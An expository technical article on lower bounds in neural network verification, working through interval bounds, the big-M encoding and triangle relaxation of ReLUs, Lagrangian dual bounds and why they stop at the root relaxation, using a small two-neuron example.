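# Relaxation and Lagrangian dual bounds in neural network verification: when a lower bound certifies a property and when it does not

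## Verification as a test of whether the smallest margin is above zero

Neural network verification means proving mathematically, rather than by testing samples, that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. The requirement might be that an image classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly, or that a collision avoidance system never reports a clear path while another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such requirements can usually be rewritten as a claim that one number, the margin, stays above zero for every input in the set. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so most verifiers begin with a lower bound, which is easier to compute and provably lies at or below the smallest margin. If the lower bound is positive, so is the smallest margin, and the requirement holds. The two standard ways of computing such bounds are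 relaxation, which makes the problem easier by allowing extra solutions, and Lagrangian duality, which replaces constraints with weighted penalties.

Interest in the problem grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), added a safety-critical example with 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers now also test verifiers on networks for aircraft taxiing, component wear, power grids, database systems and the screening of chatbot queries. These are all benchmarks in the yearly contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

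### The network and the input set

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z, and in the networks considered here that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

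The neuron is active if z is positive, in which case z passes through unchanged, and inactive if z is negative, in which case the output is 0. The last layer usually has no activation function, so its outputs are plain weighted sums. In a classifier, these outputs are the class scores, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The ReLUs make verification hard. Without them, the network would be a single linear function, which can be minimised over a box with one line of arithmetic. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once we know which neurons are active, the network is linear on the part of the input set where that pattern holds.

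The input set is usually a box around a known input x₀, such as a photograph with a known label. The box contains every x that differs from x₀ by at most a radius ε (epsilon) in each coordinate. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 2/255, which lets each coordinate move up or down by up to two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Each coordinate can then take up to 5 of these levels, so the box can contain as many as 5^3072 images that use only these levels, too many to test one by one.

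Boxes can also be built from text. In the chatbot benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the input set is the smallest box containing the vectors of a sentence and its generated rewordings. A proof covers every vector in the box, but verification does not show whether the box contains every rewording a real user might type. Similarly, a proof about the box around one photograph does not carry over to another photograph.

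### From a property to a margin

Take a classifier with three classes and scores y₀, y₁ and y₂, where class 0 is the correct one. The property to prove is that y₀ exceeds both y₁ and y₂ for every input in the box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, express it by attaching one more linear layer to the network, with the weights

C = [ 1 −1 0 ; 1 0 −1 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the scores by C gives two new outputs, y₀ − y₁ and y₀ − y₂. Each is a margin: the true class's score minus a rival's. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 rivals and therefore K − 1 margins, and all of them must be positive throughout the box. If the requirement is stricter, say that the true class must lead by more than some amount m, the extra layer gets a bias of −m and nothing else changes.

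The extra layer does not even make the network larger. The original last layer is already linear, with each score of the form yᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer. So

y₀ − y₁ = (w₀ − w₁)·h + (b₀ − b₁)

which is just another linear layer with a single output. 

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sets up the problem in this form, with the difference of two rows of weights as the objective. From here on, f(x) is that single output, the margin at input x.

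Properties that don't involve class labels can also be expressed as margins. In one database benchmark, a network predicts a single number y, which must stay between limits l and u. The two margins are y − l and u − y.

Some properties need slightly more than a linear layer. ACAS Xu has five outputs, and the smallest determines the advisory. "Always advise clear-of-conflict when the intruder is far away" is a conjunction like the one above, with four margins that must all be positive. "Never advise clear-of-conflict when the intruder is close and on a collision course" only requires some other output to be smaller, and that output may vary from input to input, so the margin is the largest of four differences. A verifier can split a conjunction into separate minimisations, one per rival, without losing anything. Splitting the second kind of property this way can fail to prove a property that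 holds, because the largest difference may stay positive everywhere even though each difference alone falls below zero somewhere.

In every case the question is now about an optimisation problem:

minimise f(x) over all x in the input set

The property holds exactly when the smallest margin, called the true minimum, is above zero. Some papers also count a minimum of exactly zero as a success. Requiring a minimum above zero is safer for a classifier, because there is no unique highest score at a tie.

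### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The input set is a box with centre (0, 0) and radius 1. Both neurons are unstable, meaning that each one's pre-activation can be negative or positive within the box. Together they allow four patterns of activity, and f is linear within each.

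| h₁ | h₂ | f in this region | Smallest value of f | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ |
| active | inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 2.5 | 2.5 | everywhere |

The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. Checking every case was easy because there were only four. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

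The example is also easier than most because both hidden neurons enter f with a minus sign. This makes f concave, so its minimum over the box must occur at a corner, and evaluating the four corners would have been enough. In a network with mixed signs, the minimum can lie in the interior, so positive values at every corner don't prove that the minimum is above zero.

### Attacks bound the minimum from above

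The standard way to search for an input that violates the property is projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for inputs with a low margin. It starts at a point in the box, computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, and takes a step in the direction that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the box, PGD moves the point to the nearest point inside. It repeats these steps, typically from many random starting points.

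An attack such as PGD gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, because the margin at the input it ends on is a value that f takes. If that bound is zero or less, the input is a counterexample and the property is false. If the bound is positive, the margin may still be negative at an input the search never visited.

In the small network, whether PGD finds the smallest margin depends on where it starts. From (0.5, 0.2), it increases x₁ to 1 and reaches the smallest margin, 0.5, though the search itself does not show that no smaller margin exists. From (−0.5, 0), both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point, where the margin is 2.5. The same happens from starting points in a quarter of the box. Random restarts fix the problem here, but they are not guaranteed to do so in general.

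In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of the box while correctly classifying the inputs that attacks tend to find. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 escaped both PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and AutoAttack, a combination of several attack methods. The misclassified regions were very thin. In the two networks where the researchers measured it, the average distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified input was below 0.001, in boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2. A failed attack, however thorough, is therefore not a proof, though the figures do not measure how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks, because these networks were built to defeat attacks.

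### Lower bounds, soundness and completeness

Proving the property requires a lower bound on the smallest margin, which is a number L guaranteed to satisfy f(x) ≥ L for every x in the input set. If L is positive, every margin in the set is positive and no counterexample exists. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks as overestimating robustness and verifiers as underestimating it. When the two estimates are equal, the true minimum is known.

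A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties. Any method that computes a valid lower bound and claims a proof only when the bound is positive is sound in theory, though bugs and rounding errors in the software can make it unsound in practice. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would meet it.

A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, either proves each property or establishes that a counterexample exists. Solving the minimisation exactly gives a complete verifier, as did the four-row table above. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property is true, because its lower bound can be below zero when the true minimum is above zero.

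A complete verifier can need more time than is available, and if it runs out, it leaves the property undecided, as an incomplete verifier can. The original ACAS Xu verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property.

### The crudest lower bound: intervals

The cheapest way to get a lower bound is to track, for each neuron, only the interval in which its value must lie. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls this method, interval bound propagation, the least expensive incomplete verifier. It rests on an exact formula for a linear function over a box. If the box has centre c and radius rᵢ in coordinate i, then

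smallest value of v·x = v·c − Σ |vᵢ| rᵢ

and the largest value has a plus sign in place of the minus. The reasoning is short: each coordinate can move independently, so each goes to whichever end of its range hurts most.

In the small network the first pre-activation is x₁ + x₂, with centre 0 and radius 1 in both coordinates, so it lies between −2 and 2. The same holds for x₁ − x₂. ReLU turns the interval [−2, 2] into [0, 2], and so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2. Applying the formula once more, to the last layer, gives

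f ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5

This lower bound is valid, but it cannot certify the property because it is negative. The property is true, since the true minimum is 0.5.

Each neuron's interval is exact, since h₁ reaches 2 at (1, 1), where h₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. Their sum never exceeds 2, but the interval calculation gives an upper bound of 4 because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same two inputs. This loss of precision tends to build up in a deeper network, since each later layer starts from a box that already contains combinations of values no input can produce.

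This matters less when the property holds by a wide margin. If the constant in f were 4.5 instead of 2.5, the same interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of 0.5, which would prove the property with little more computation than running the network.

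## Computing the root relaxation: binary variables allowed to be fractional

Writing the whole network as one system of linear constraints gives a tighter bound than intervals do. The weighted sums are already linear, but the ReLUs are not, so the usual approach is to give each unstable neuron a binary indicator d, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The minimisation then becomes a mixed-integer program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Letting each indicator take any value from 0 to 1 turns this into a linear program, which is far easier to solve. Its minimum is a lower bound on the smallest margin.

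### Encoding one neuron exactly

Take a neuron with pre-activation z and output h, and suppose that z always lies between two known numbers l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode h = max(0, z) as

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·d

h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

d ∈ {0, 1}

When d = 0, the constraint h ≤ u·d becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. Since h ≥ z, the pre-activation z must then be zero or negative, as it should be for an inactive neuron. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which adds no restriction because h = 0 and z ≥ l.

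When d = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h ≥ 0, the pre-activation z must be zero or positive. The constraint h ≤ u·d becomes h ≤ u, which always holds because z never exceeds u. If z = 0, d can be 0 or 1, and h = 0 either way.

Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that switches a constraint off when it should not apply. Here u and −l serve as the M constants. Larger constants would also give a correct encoding, but they would weaken the relaxation.

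A stable neuron needs no indicator. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 48,064 ReLUs. For boxes of radius 0.1, they proved all but about 312 stable on an average image, so only those needed indicators.

The full program minimises f over the inputs, pre-activations, outputs and indicators, subject to the box, the weighted sums and the encoding of every unstable neuron. Its minimum equals the true minimum, so it is as hard to solve as the original problem.

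### From the indicator to the triangle

The root relaxation replaces d ∈ {0, 1} with 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 for every unstable neuron. It is named after the root of the branch-and-bound tree, which is the problem before branching fixes any indicator.

Once d can be fractional, it can be eliminated. For a given z, the output h can be no larger than the smaller of u·d and z − l(1 − d). As d increases, u·d rises and z − l(1 − d) falls, because l is negative. The smaller of the two is therefore largest where they are equal:

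u·d = z − l(1 − d), which gives d = (z − l)/(u − l)

Putting this value of d into h ≤ u·d gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, prove the equivalence this way. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z do not contain d, so they stay the same. With z on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the new inequality keeps h on or below the line joining the ReLU's endpoints.

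*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the same triangle without using indicators. Its verifier is called Planet, so the triangle relaxation is also known as the Planet relaxation. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so any linear inequality in z and h alone that shrinks the triangle also cuts off part of that graph.

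A looser relaxation replaces the sloping upper bound with the flat bound h ≤ u. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) identify this as the relaxation Reluplex uses and show that Planet's is tighter. Since z is at most u, the sloping bound never exceeds the flat one.

The triangle is exact at z = l and z = u, where its upper and lower sides meet. It is loosest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −l·u/(u − l), which is 1 for l = −2 and u = 2.

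### Why the relaxed minimum is a safe bound

Choose any input in the box and run the network on it. Record every pre-activation and output, and set each indicator to 1 or 0 according to the sign of its neuron's pre-activation. These values satisfy every constraint of the relaxed program, and the objective takes the value f(x). The relaxed program therefore searches a set that contains every real run of the network, plus other combinations of values that no input produces. Adding candidates to a minimisation can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. So

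minimum of the relaxed program ≤ true minimum

The argument holds only if l and u are valid bounds, but they need not be tight. If u were too small, the triangle would cut off values the network can reach, and the computed number could lie above the true minimum. The computed number must also be the linear program's minimum or a number proved to lie below it. A solver that stops early at a point satisfying all the constraints gives only an upper bound on the relaxed minimum, which need not be a lower bound on the true minimum.

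### The root bound of the small network

In the small network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2, so l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The upper side of each triangle is

h ≤ 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1

and therefore

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

When we add these, x₂ cancels:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Since f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the root bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The relaxed program reaches this value at x = (1, 0), among other points. At that input the relaxed solution and the real network compare as follows.

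| At x = (1, 0) | Relaxed program | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| d₁ and d₂ | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| f | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At d = (z − l)/(u − l) = 0.75, both upper limits on h equal 1.5, since u·d = 2 × 0.75 and z − l(1 − d) = 1 + 2 × 0.25. No neuron in the real network can be three-quarters active. At this input, each real neuron outputs 1, and the real margin is 0.5.

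Every point with x₁ = 1 gives the same relaxed minimum, but the indicators differ from point to point. At (1, 1), for example, d₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2, which is the value the network computes, while d₂ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1, although the true value of h₂ is 0. Which indicators are fractional can therefore depend on which of the tied solutions the solver returns.

The bound of −0.5 is better than the −1.5 from intervals because the triangle's upper side is sloped. The slope makes the limit on each h depend on the inputs, so raising x₂ loosens the limit on h₁ and tightens the limit on h₂ by the same amount. Reluplex's line is flat, so it allows h₁ = h₂ = 2 at (1, 0) and gives −1.5 again.

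But −0.5 is still negative, so it does not prove the property, even though the property is true. The relaxation gap, meaning the true minimum minus the lower bound, is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the constant in f were 3.25 instead of 2.5, the same triangles would give a bound of 0.25 and prove the property, while intervals would give −0.75 and fail to prove it.

Gaps of this kind also matter on trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance from each of 100 images to the nearest misclassified input, using small digit classifiers that had not been trained to be robust. They compared these distances with those that several relaxation-based verifiers could certify. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the best certified distance was on average less than half the exact one.

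### Finding l and u, one layer at a time

The triangles depend on l and u, so a verifier has to compute these bounds before it can set up the linear program. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds for the first hidden layer. In the small network, more work on the values −2 and 2 would therefore not improve the root bound.

From the second layer on, intervals lose precision, and linear programming can give tighter bounds. In the procedure Bunel and colleagues describe, the verifier minimises and then maximises each pre-activation in a layer, subject to the constraints for all earlier layers. It uses the results as l and u for that layer, adds the layer's triangles to the linear program, and moves to the next layer.

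To see what is at stake, suppose the small network had a second hidden layer, containing a neuron with pre-activation

z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The smallest value of z₃ is −1, which the network reaches when h₁ and h₂ are both inactive. The upper bound u depends on the method used to compute it. Intervals allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 4, so u = 3. The linear program limits the sum to 3, so u = 2. The real sum never exceeds 2, so the exact bound is u = 1. At an input where z₃ = 1, the real output is 1, but the triangle allows outputs up to 1.5 with the interval bound, about 1.33 with the linear program's bound, and 1 with the exact bound.

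Tighter bounds can also remove a triangle. If the constant in z₃ were −3.5 instead of −1, intervals would give a range from −3.5 to 0.5, so the neuron would need an indicator. The linear program would give a range from −3.5 to −0.5, which proves the neuron inactive. Its output is then exactly 0, and it adds no relaxation error of its own.

Errors in l and u carry forward. A wider triangle in one layer allows a wider range of inputs to the next, which widens the triangles there, and so on to the output. Liao and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with layers of 100 neurons. They computed third-layer bounds twice, once using second-layer bounds from the linear program and once using those from a more exact method that keeps some indicators binary. The third-layer bounds were much tighter with the more exact method.

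Loose constants can make verification much slower. Several early verifiers used a single number M = max(−l, u) in place of both −l and u. The encoding stays correct, but the upper side of the relaxation becomes h ≤ (z + M)/2. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 9, the triangle relaxation allows an output of at most 0.9 at z = 0, whereas the version with M = 9 allows 4.5. When Tjeng and colleagues made this substitution in their verifier, the mean time per image on one digit classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600. Computing bounds before the main solve took 4,465 of those seconds, presumably because the weaker relaxations left many more neurons classified as unstable.

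Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, found the same sensitivity outside verification. They used ReLU networks as surrogates for the physics of pipe flow in an oil production problem. Tightening the bounds allowed them to solve the problem to optimality, when otherwise they had found no feasible solution in the time available.

Computing good bounds also takes time, because the method needs two linear programs for each neuron. Tjeng and colleagues reduce the work by computing interval bounds first and solving linear programs only for neurons whose sign those bounds leave undetermined. On the same digit classifier, this cut the mean time per image from 7.8 seconds to 3.5 without weakening the encoding. Ehlers instead does more computation to tighten the bounds. After the first round, the verifier can use the new bounds to build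 a tighter linear program and bound every neuron again. Ehlers also adds the condition that the property fails. The resulting l and u then need to hold only for possible counterexamples, so they can be tighter.

### What the triangles leave out

Since l and u are exact in the small network, they do not cause its relaxation gap. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the Planet relaxation as the convex hull of each non-linearity "treated independently". One source of the gap is this independence, which means that the triangle for h₁ does not involve h₂.

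Even for a single neuron, the triangle discards information because it depends only on the pre-activation z, not on the inputs that produced it. At x = (1, −1), for example, z₁ = 0, so the triangle allows h₁ to be as large as 1. The tightest convex relaxation built from the inputs contains only real input-output pairs and their averages. Since (1, −1) is a corner of the box, it is not an average of other points in the box, so this relaxation allows only the real output there, h₁ = 0.

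Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) use this construction in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* to show that the big-M relaxation can be arbitrarily loose. For a neuron that adds up an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ, the error at such a corner is at least nγ/2. With two inputs and γ = 1, this is the error of 1 in the small network. With 3,072 inputs and γ = 2/255, as for the colour images described earlier, it is about 12, at a point where the neuron's real output is 0.

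### The root bound that a commercial solver reports

A user can give the mixed-integer encoding directly to a commercial solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX. Before branching, the solver reports a bound for the root of its search tree, which can be higher than the minimum of the linear program derived above.

The solver first runs presolve, which simplifies the problem and can use the fact that d must be 0 or 1 to tighten constants or fix some indicators. It then adds cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that every solution with whole-number indicators satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. A cut removes part of the relaxed set without removing any real run of the network, so the minimum can rise and is still a valid lower bound. For the small network, a solver might therefore report a root bound above −0.5.

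Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of cuts on 100 robustness problems for a convolutional digit classifier. They maximise the rival's score minus the true class's score, so their figures are negated here to give lower bounds on the margin. With Gurobi's cuts turned off, the average root bound was −302 after 3 seconds. With the default cuts it was −247, about 18% closer to zero, but the solver took 613 seconds. With a limit of 15 seconds, the cuts improved the bound by less than 4%. All of these averages are far too low to prove a property. The comparison does not measure the effect of presolve.

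In other cases the solver settles a problem mainly by adding cuts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, gave a commercial solver tight values of l and u and ran it on 30 problems from the 2021 verification competition. It verified 15, while the best competition entries had verified 11. They found that the solver explored far fewer branches than specialised verifiers, because the cuts it generated before branching were often enough to settle a problem with little further search. So when a solver's log shows a property proved at the root, the plain linear program may still have had a negative minimum.

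Declaring every indicator continuous from the start gives the plain root relaxation. The solver then has no integrality constraints to exploit, and presolve leaves the minimum unchanged. Published root bounds are comparable only if they were computed with the same l and u and the same treatment of cuts.

On large networks, a solver may be unable to compute either kind of root bound in time. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that a mixed-integer solver may reach its time limit before it returns a single cut. They also judge that the linear program takes too much computation to scale. Most verifiers now use faster methods that compute a bound without solving the program exactly.

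## Computing a bound from the Lagrangian dual

Most of the faster methods use Lagrangian duality. The verifier removes the equations that link each layer of the network to the next and adds a penalty term to the objective for each one. Each penalty is the amount by which its equation fails, multiplied by a chosen number called the multiplier. The problem then separates into pieces small enough that a formula gives the minimum of each. The sum of these minima is a lower bound on the true minimum for every choice of multipliers, and the best choice makes it equal to the value of the root relaxation.

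### Attaching the multipliers

The derivation below follows Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues' *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018). They maximise the violation of a property, so the signs here are reversed.

Number the hidden layers from 1 to n and write h₀ for the input x. The network is then a list of equations, two for each layer k:

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

hₖ = ReLU(zₖ)

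The margin is f = w·hₙ + c. Each layer equation receives a vector of multipliers μₖ, with one entry per neuron. Each activation equation receives a similar vector λₖ, except the last, which we substitute directly into the margin. The result is the Lagrangian:

w·ReLU(zₙ) + c + Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖhₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(hₖ − ReLU(zₖ))

The first sum runs over all n layers and the second over layers 1 to n − 1. For fixed multipliers, the verifier minimises this expression over every x in the box, every zₖ between its bounds lₖ and uₖ, and every hₖ between ReLU(lₖ) and ReLU(uₖ). No other constraints link these variables. The minimum depends only on the multipliers and is called the dual function, written g(μ, λ).

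### Solving each piece

Every term of the Lagrangian contains only one of the variables, so the verifier can minimise over each variable separately.

The input appears only in −(W₁ᵀμ₁)·x. This is a linear function over a box, and the formula behind interval bounds gives its minimum.

For k < n, the output h of a neuron in layer k enters the Lagrangian as the term a·h, where a is that neuron's entry in λₖ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. This term is smallest at the lower end of h's range if a is positive and at the upper end if a is negative.

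The pre-activation z of a neuron appears as μz − λ·max(0, z), where μ and λ are now that neuron's own multipliers. In the last hidden layer, λ stands for minus the neuron's weight in w. The expression is linear on either side of zero, so for an unstable neuron its minimum is at l, 0 or u:

smallest value = min( μl, 0, (μ − λ)u )

Adding the three sets of minima to the constant c − Σ μₖ·bₖ gives g. The largest computation is multiplying the multipliers by each weight matrix once, which takes about as much work as one backward pass in training.

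The method also works for activ
functions other than ReLU. A sigmoid or tanh neuron again leads to a minimisation over one number, and Dvijotham and colleagues give formulas for both. The input set can be a box or any other set over which linear functions are easy to minimise. For example, if an attacker may change at most ten pixels of an image, the verifier subtracts only the ten largest of the terms |vᵢ|rᵢ in the box formula.

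### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Choose any input x in the box and run the network on it. The recorded values satisfy all the equations, so every multiplied term is zero and the Lagrangian equals f(x). These values also lie within the ranges over which the verifier minimises, as long as l and u are valid bounds. The minimum therefore cannot exceed f(x). Since x was arbitrary,

g(μ, λ) ≤ true minimum

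This inequality is called weak duality. Its proof assumes nothing about the multipliers, so they may come from a guess, a rule of thumb or an optimisation that ran out of time. A verifier can stop as soon as g is above zero, or whenever its time is up, and still have a valid bound, whereas a linear-programming solver that stops early may not have one.

Multipliers on equations can have either sign. A multiplier on an inequality must have the sign that keeps its term at or below zero whenever the inequality holds, and the same proof then works. Verifiers use inequality multipliers for cuts and for the constraints that branching adds.

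Maximising g gives the best bound. g is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in the multipliers, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues maximise it by supergradient ascent, a version of gradient ascent for concave functions with kinks. At each step, the verifier finds the minimising values of x, z and h for the current multipliers, computes how far they are from satisfying each equation, and changes each multiplier in proportion to its equation's error. A step can overshoot and lower the bound, so the verifier keeps the best value found so far.

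### The dual of the small network

The small network has one hidden layer, so there are no λ multipliers to choose. Attach the same multiplier t to both pre-activation equations, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The Lagrangian is

2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + t(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + t(z₂ − x₁ + x₂)

The x₂ terms cancel and leave −2t·x₁, whose smallest value is −2t when t ≥ 0. Each neuron contributes the minimum of tz − ReLU(z) for z between −2 and 2. That expression equals −2t at z = −2, 0 at z = 0, and 2t − 2 at z = 2. The last of these is the smallest for t up to 0.5, and −2t is the smallest after that. So

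g = 2.5 + 2(2t − 2) − 2t = −1.5 + 2t, for t from 0 to 0.5

g = 2.5 + 2(−2t) − 2t = 2.5 − 6t, for t above 0.5

The table follows the bound as t grows. It takes x = (1, 0) as the minimising input, although any x₂ would do.

| t | Minimising z₁ and z₂ | Error in each equation | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 and 2 | 1 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | each either −2 or 2 | −3 or 1 | −0.5 |
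| 0.75 | −2 and −2 | −3 | −2.0 |

At t = 0 the equations carry no penalty, so each neuron takes the worst value in its own range, which gives the interval bound of −1.5. At t = 0.25 both equations have an error of 1, so the ascent raises both multipliers. A step size of 0.25 moves t to 0.5, its best value. A step size of 0.5 moves t to 0.75, where the bound of −2.0 is valid but worse than the bound at t = 0.25.

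Unequal multipliers do not improve the bound. Replacing x₂ with −x₂ swaps the neurons, so swapping the multipliers leaves g unchanged. Since g is concave, its value at the average of (a, b) and (b, a), which has equal entries, is at least g(a, b). Negative values of t give bounds below −1.5. The best dual bound is therefore −0.5, equal to the value of the root relaxation, and the property remains unproved.

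### Why the bound stops at the root relaxation

The best Lagrangian bound does not beat the relaxation's, even though the Lagrangian contains the true ReLU rather than the triangle. Each neuron's piece minimises μz − λh, which is linear in z and h, over the graph of the ReLU. Replacing a set with its convex hull does not change the minimum of a linear function over it, and the convex hull of this graph is the triangle. The candidates l, 0 and u correspond to the triangle's corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

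The function g is therefore the same, for every choice of multipliers, as the dual function of a problem with triangles in place of ReLUs. That problem is the root relaxation, a linear program, and for linear programs the best dual value equals the minimum, a fact called strong duality. So

largest value of g = minimum of the root relaxation

when both use the same l and u. Dvijotham and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks. For this reason they ran their image experiments mainly on tanh and sigmoid networks, since with ReLUs the optimum would only have reproduced the linear program's bound.

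Salman and colleagues extended the equality to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over disjoint windows. The convex hull of each function's graph then replaces the triangle. The relaxed problem is no longer a linear program, so they had to prove strong duality separately. The usual condition for strong duality, that some point satisfies every inequality strictly, can fail here, for instance when branching forces an earlier neuron to the edge of its range.

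In the small network, the multiplier t = 0.5 makes each neuron's piece equal to −1 at both z = −2 and z = 2. The input piece is smallest at x₁ = 1, and with x₂ = 0 the equations would require z = 1, which is neither −2 nor 2. A mixture with weight 0.75 on z = 2 and 0.25 on z = −2 does average to 1, and the corresponding outputs, 2 and 0, average to 1.5. This is the relaxed solution found earlier, with h = 1.5 and d = 0.75, where the fractional indicator d is the weight of the active case, z = 2.

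### The integrality property

In integer programming, the same limit follows from Geoffrion's integrality property. Suppose a Lagrangian dual keeps some constraints of an integer program and attaches multipliers to the rest. Its best bound is the minimum of the objective over all points that satisfy the constraints with multipliers and lie in the convex hull of the integer solutions to the kept constraints. If dropping the integer requirement from the kept constraints already gives that hull, this best bound equals the linear-programming bound.

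Here the dual keeps the encoding of each neuron by itself. An inactive neuron has d = 0, h = 0 and z equal to some p between l and 0. An active one has d = 1 and h = z = q, for some q between 0 and u. Mixing the two cases with weights 1 − d and d gives

z = (1 − d)p + dq

h = dq

As q varies, h takes every value from 0 to u·d. As p varies, z − h takes every value from l(1 − d) to 0. Written out, these ranges are

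h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·d, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

which are the four inequalities of the big-M encoding. A single neuron's encoding is therefore already the convex hull of its two cases, and the integrality property applies. With l and u fixed, no dual that handles the neurons one at a time can beat the root relaxation, however good its multipliers are.

### Keeping several neurons together

A dual can give a tighter bound if its pieces contain more than one neuron. In the small network, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, and both quantities lie between −2 and 2. The pair (z₁, z₂) must therefore lie in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), whereas separate bounds on z₁ and z₂ allow the whole square around it.

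Keep both neurons in one piece, minimise over the diamond, and set the multipliers to zero. The piece is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and its smallest value over the diamond is −2, at (2, 0) or (0, 2). The dual bound is

2.5 − 2 = 0.5

This is the true minimum, so the property is proved. Adding the diamond to the linear program would not have changed the program's bound, because the diamond follows from equations already in the program. The relaxed solution with z₁ = z₂ = 1 lies on the diamond's edge. The dual gives a better bound because it minimises over the two exact ReLUs jointly. The two triangles together are looser than the convex hull of that joint problem, so the integrality property no longer holds.

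The diamond is a zonotope, the shape produced by applying a linear map to a box and then shifting it. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced ZonoDual, which uses zonotopes instead of boxes at every layer. It first computes, layer by layer, a zonotope containing every reachable pre-activation. The dual then splits the problem for a deep network into subproblems, each of which minimises a combination of z and ReLU(z) over one zonotope. Solving one of these subproblems exactly is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard.

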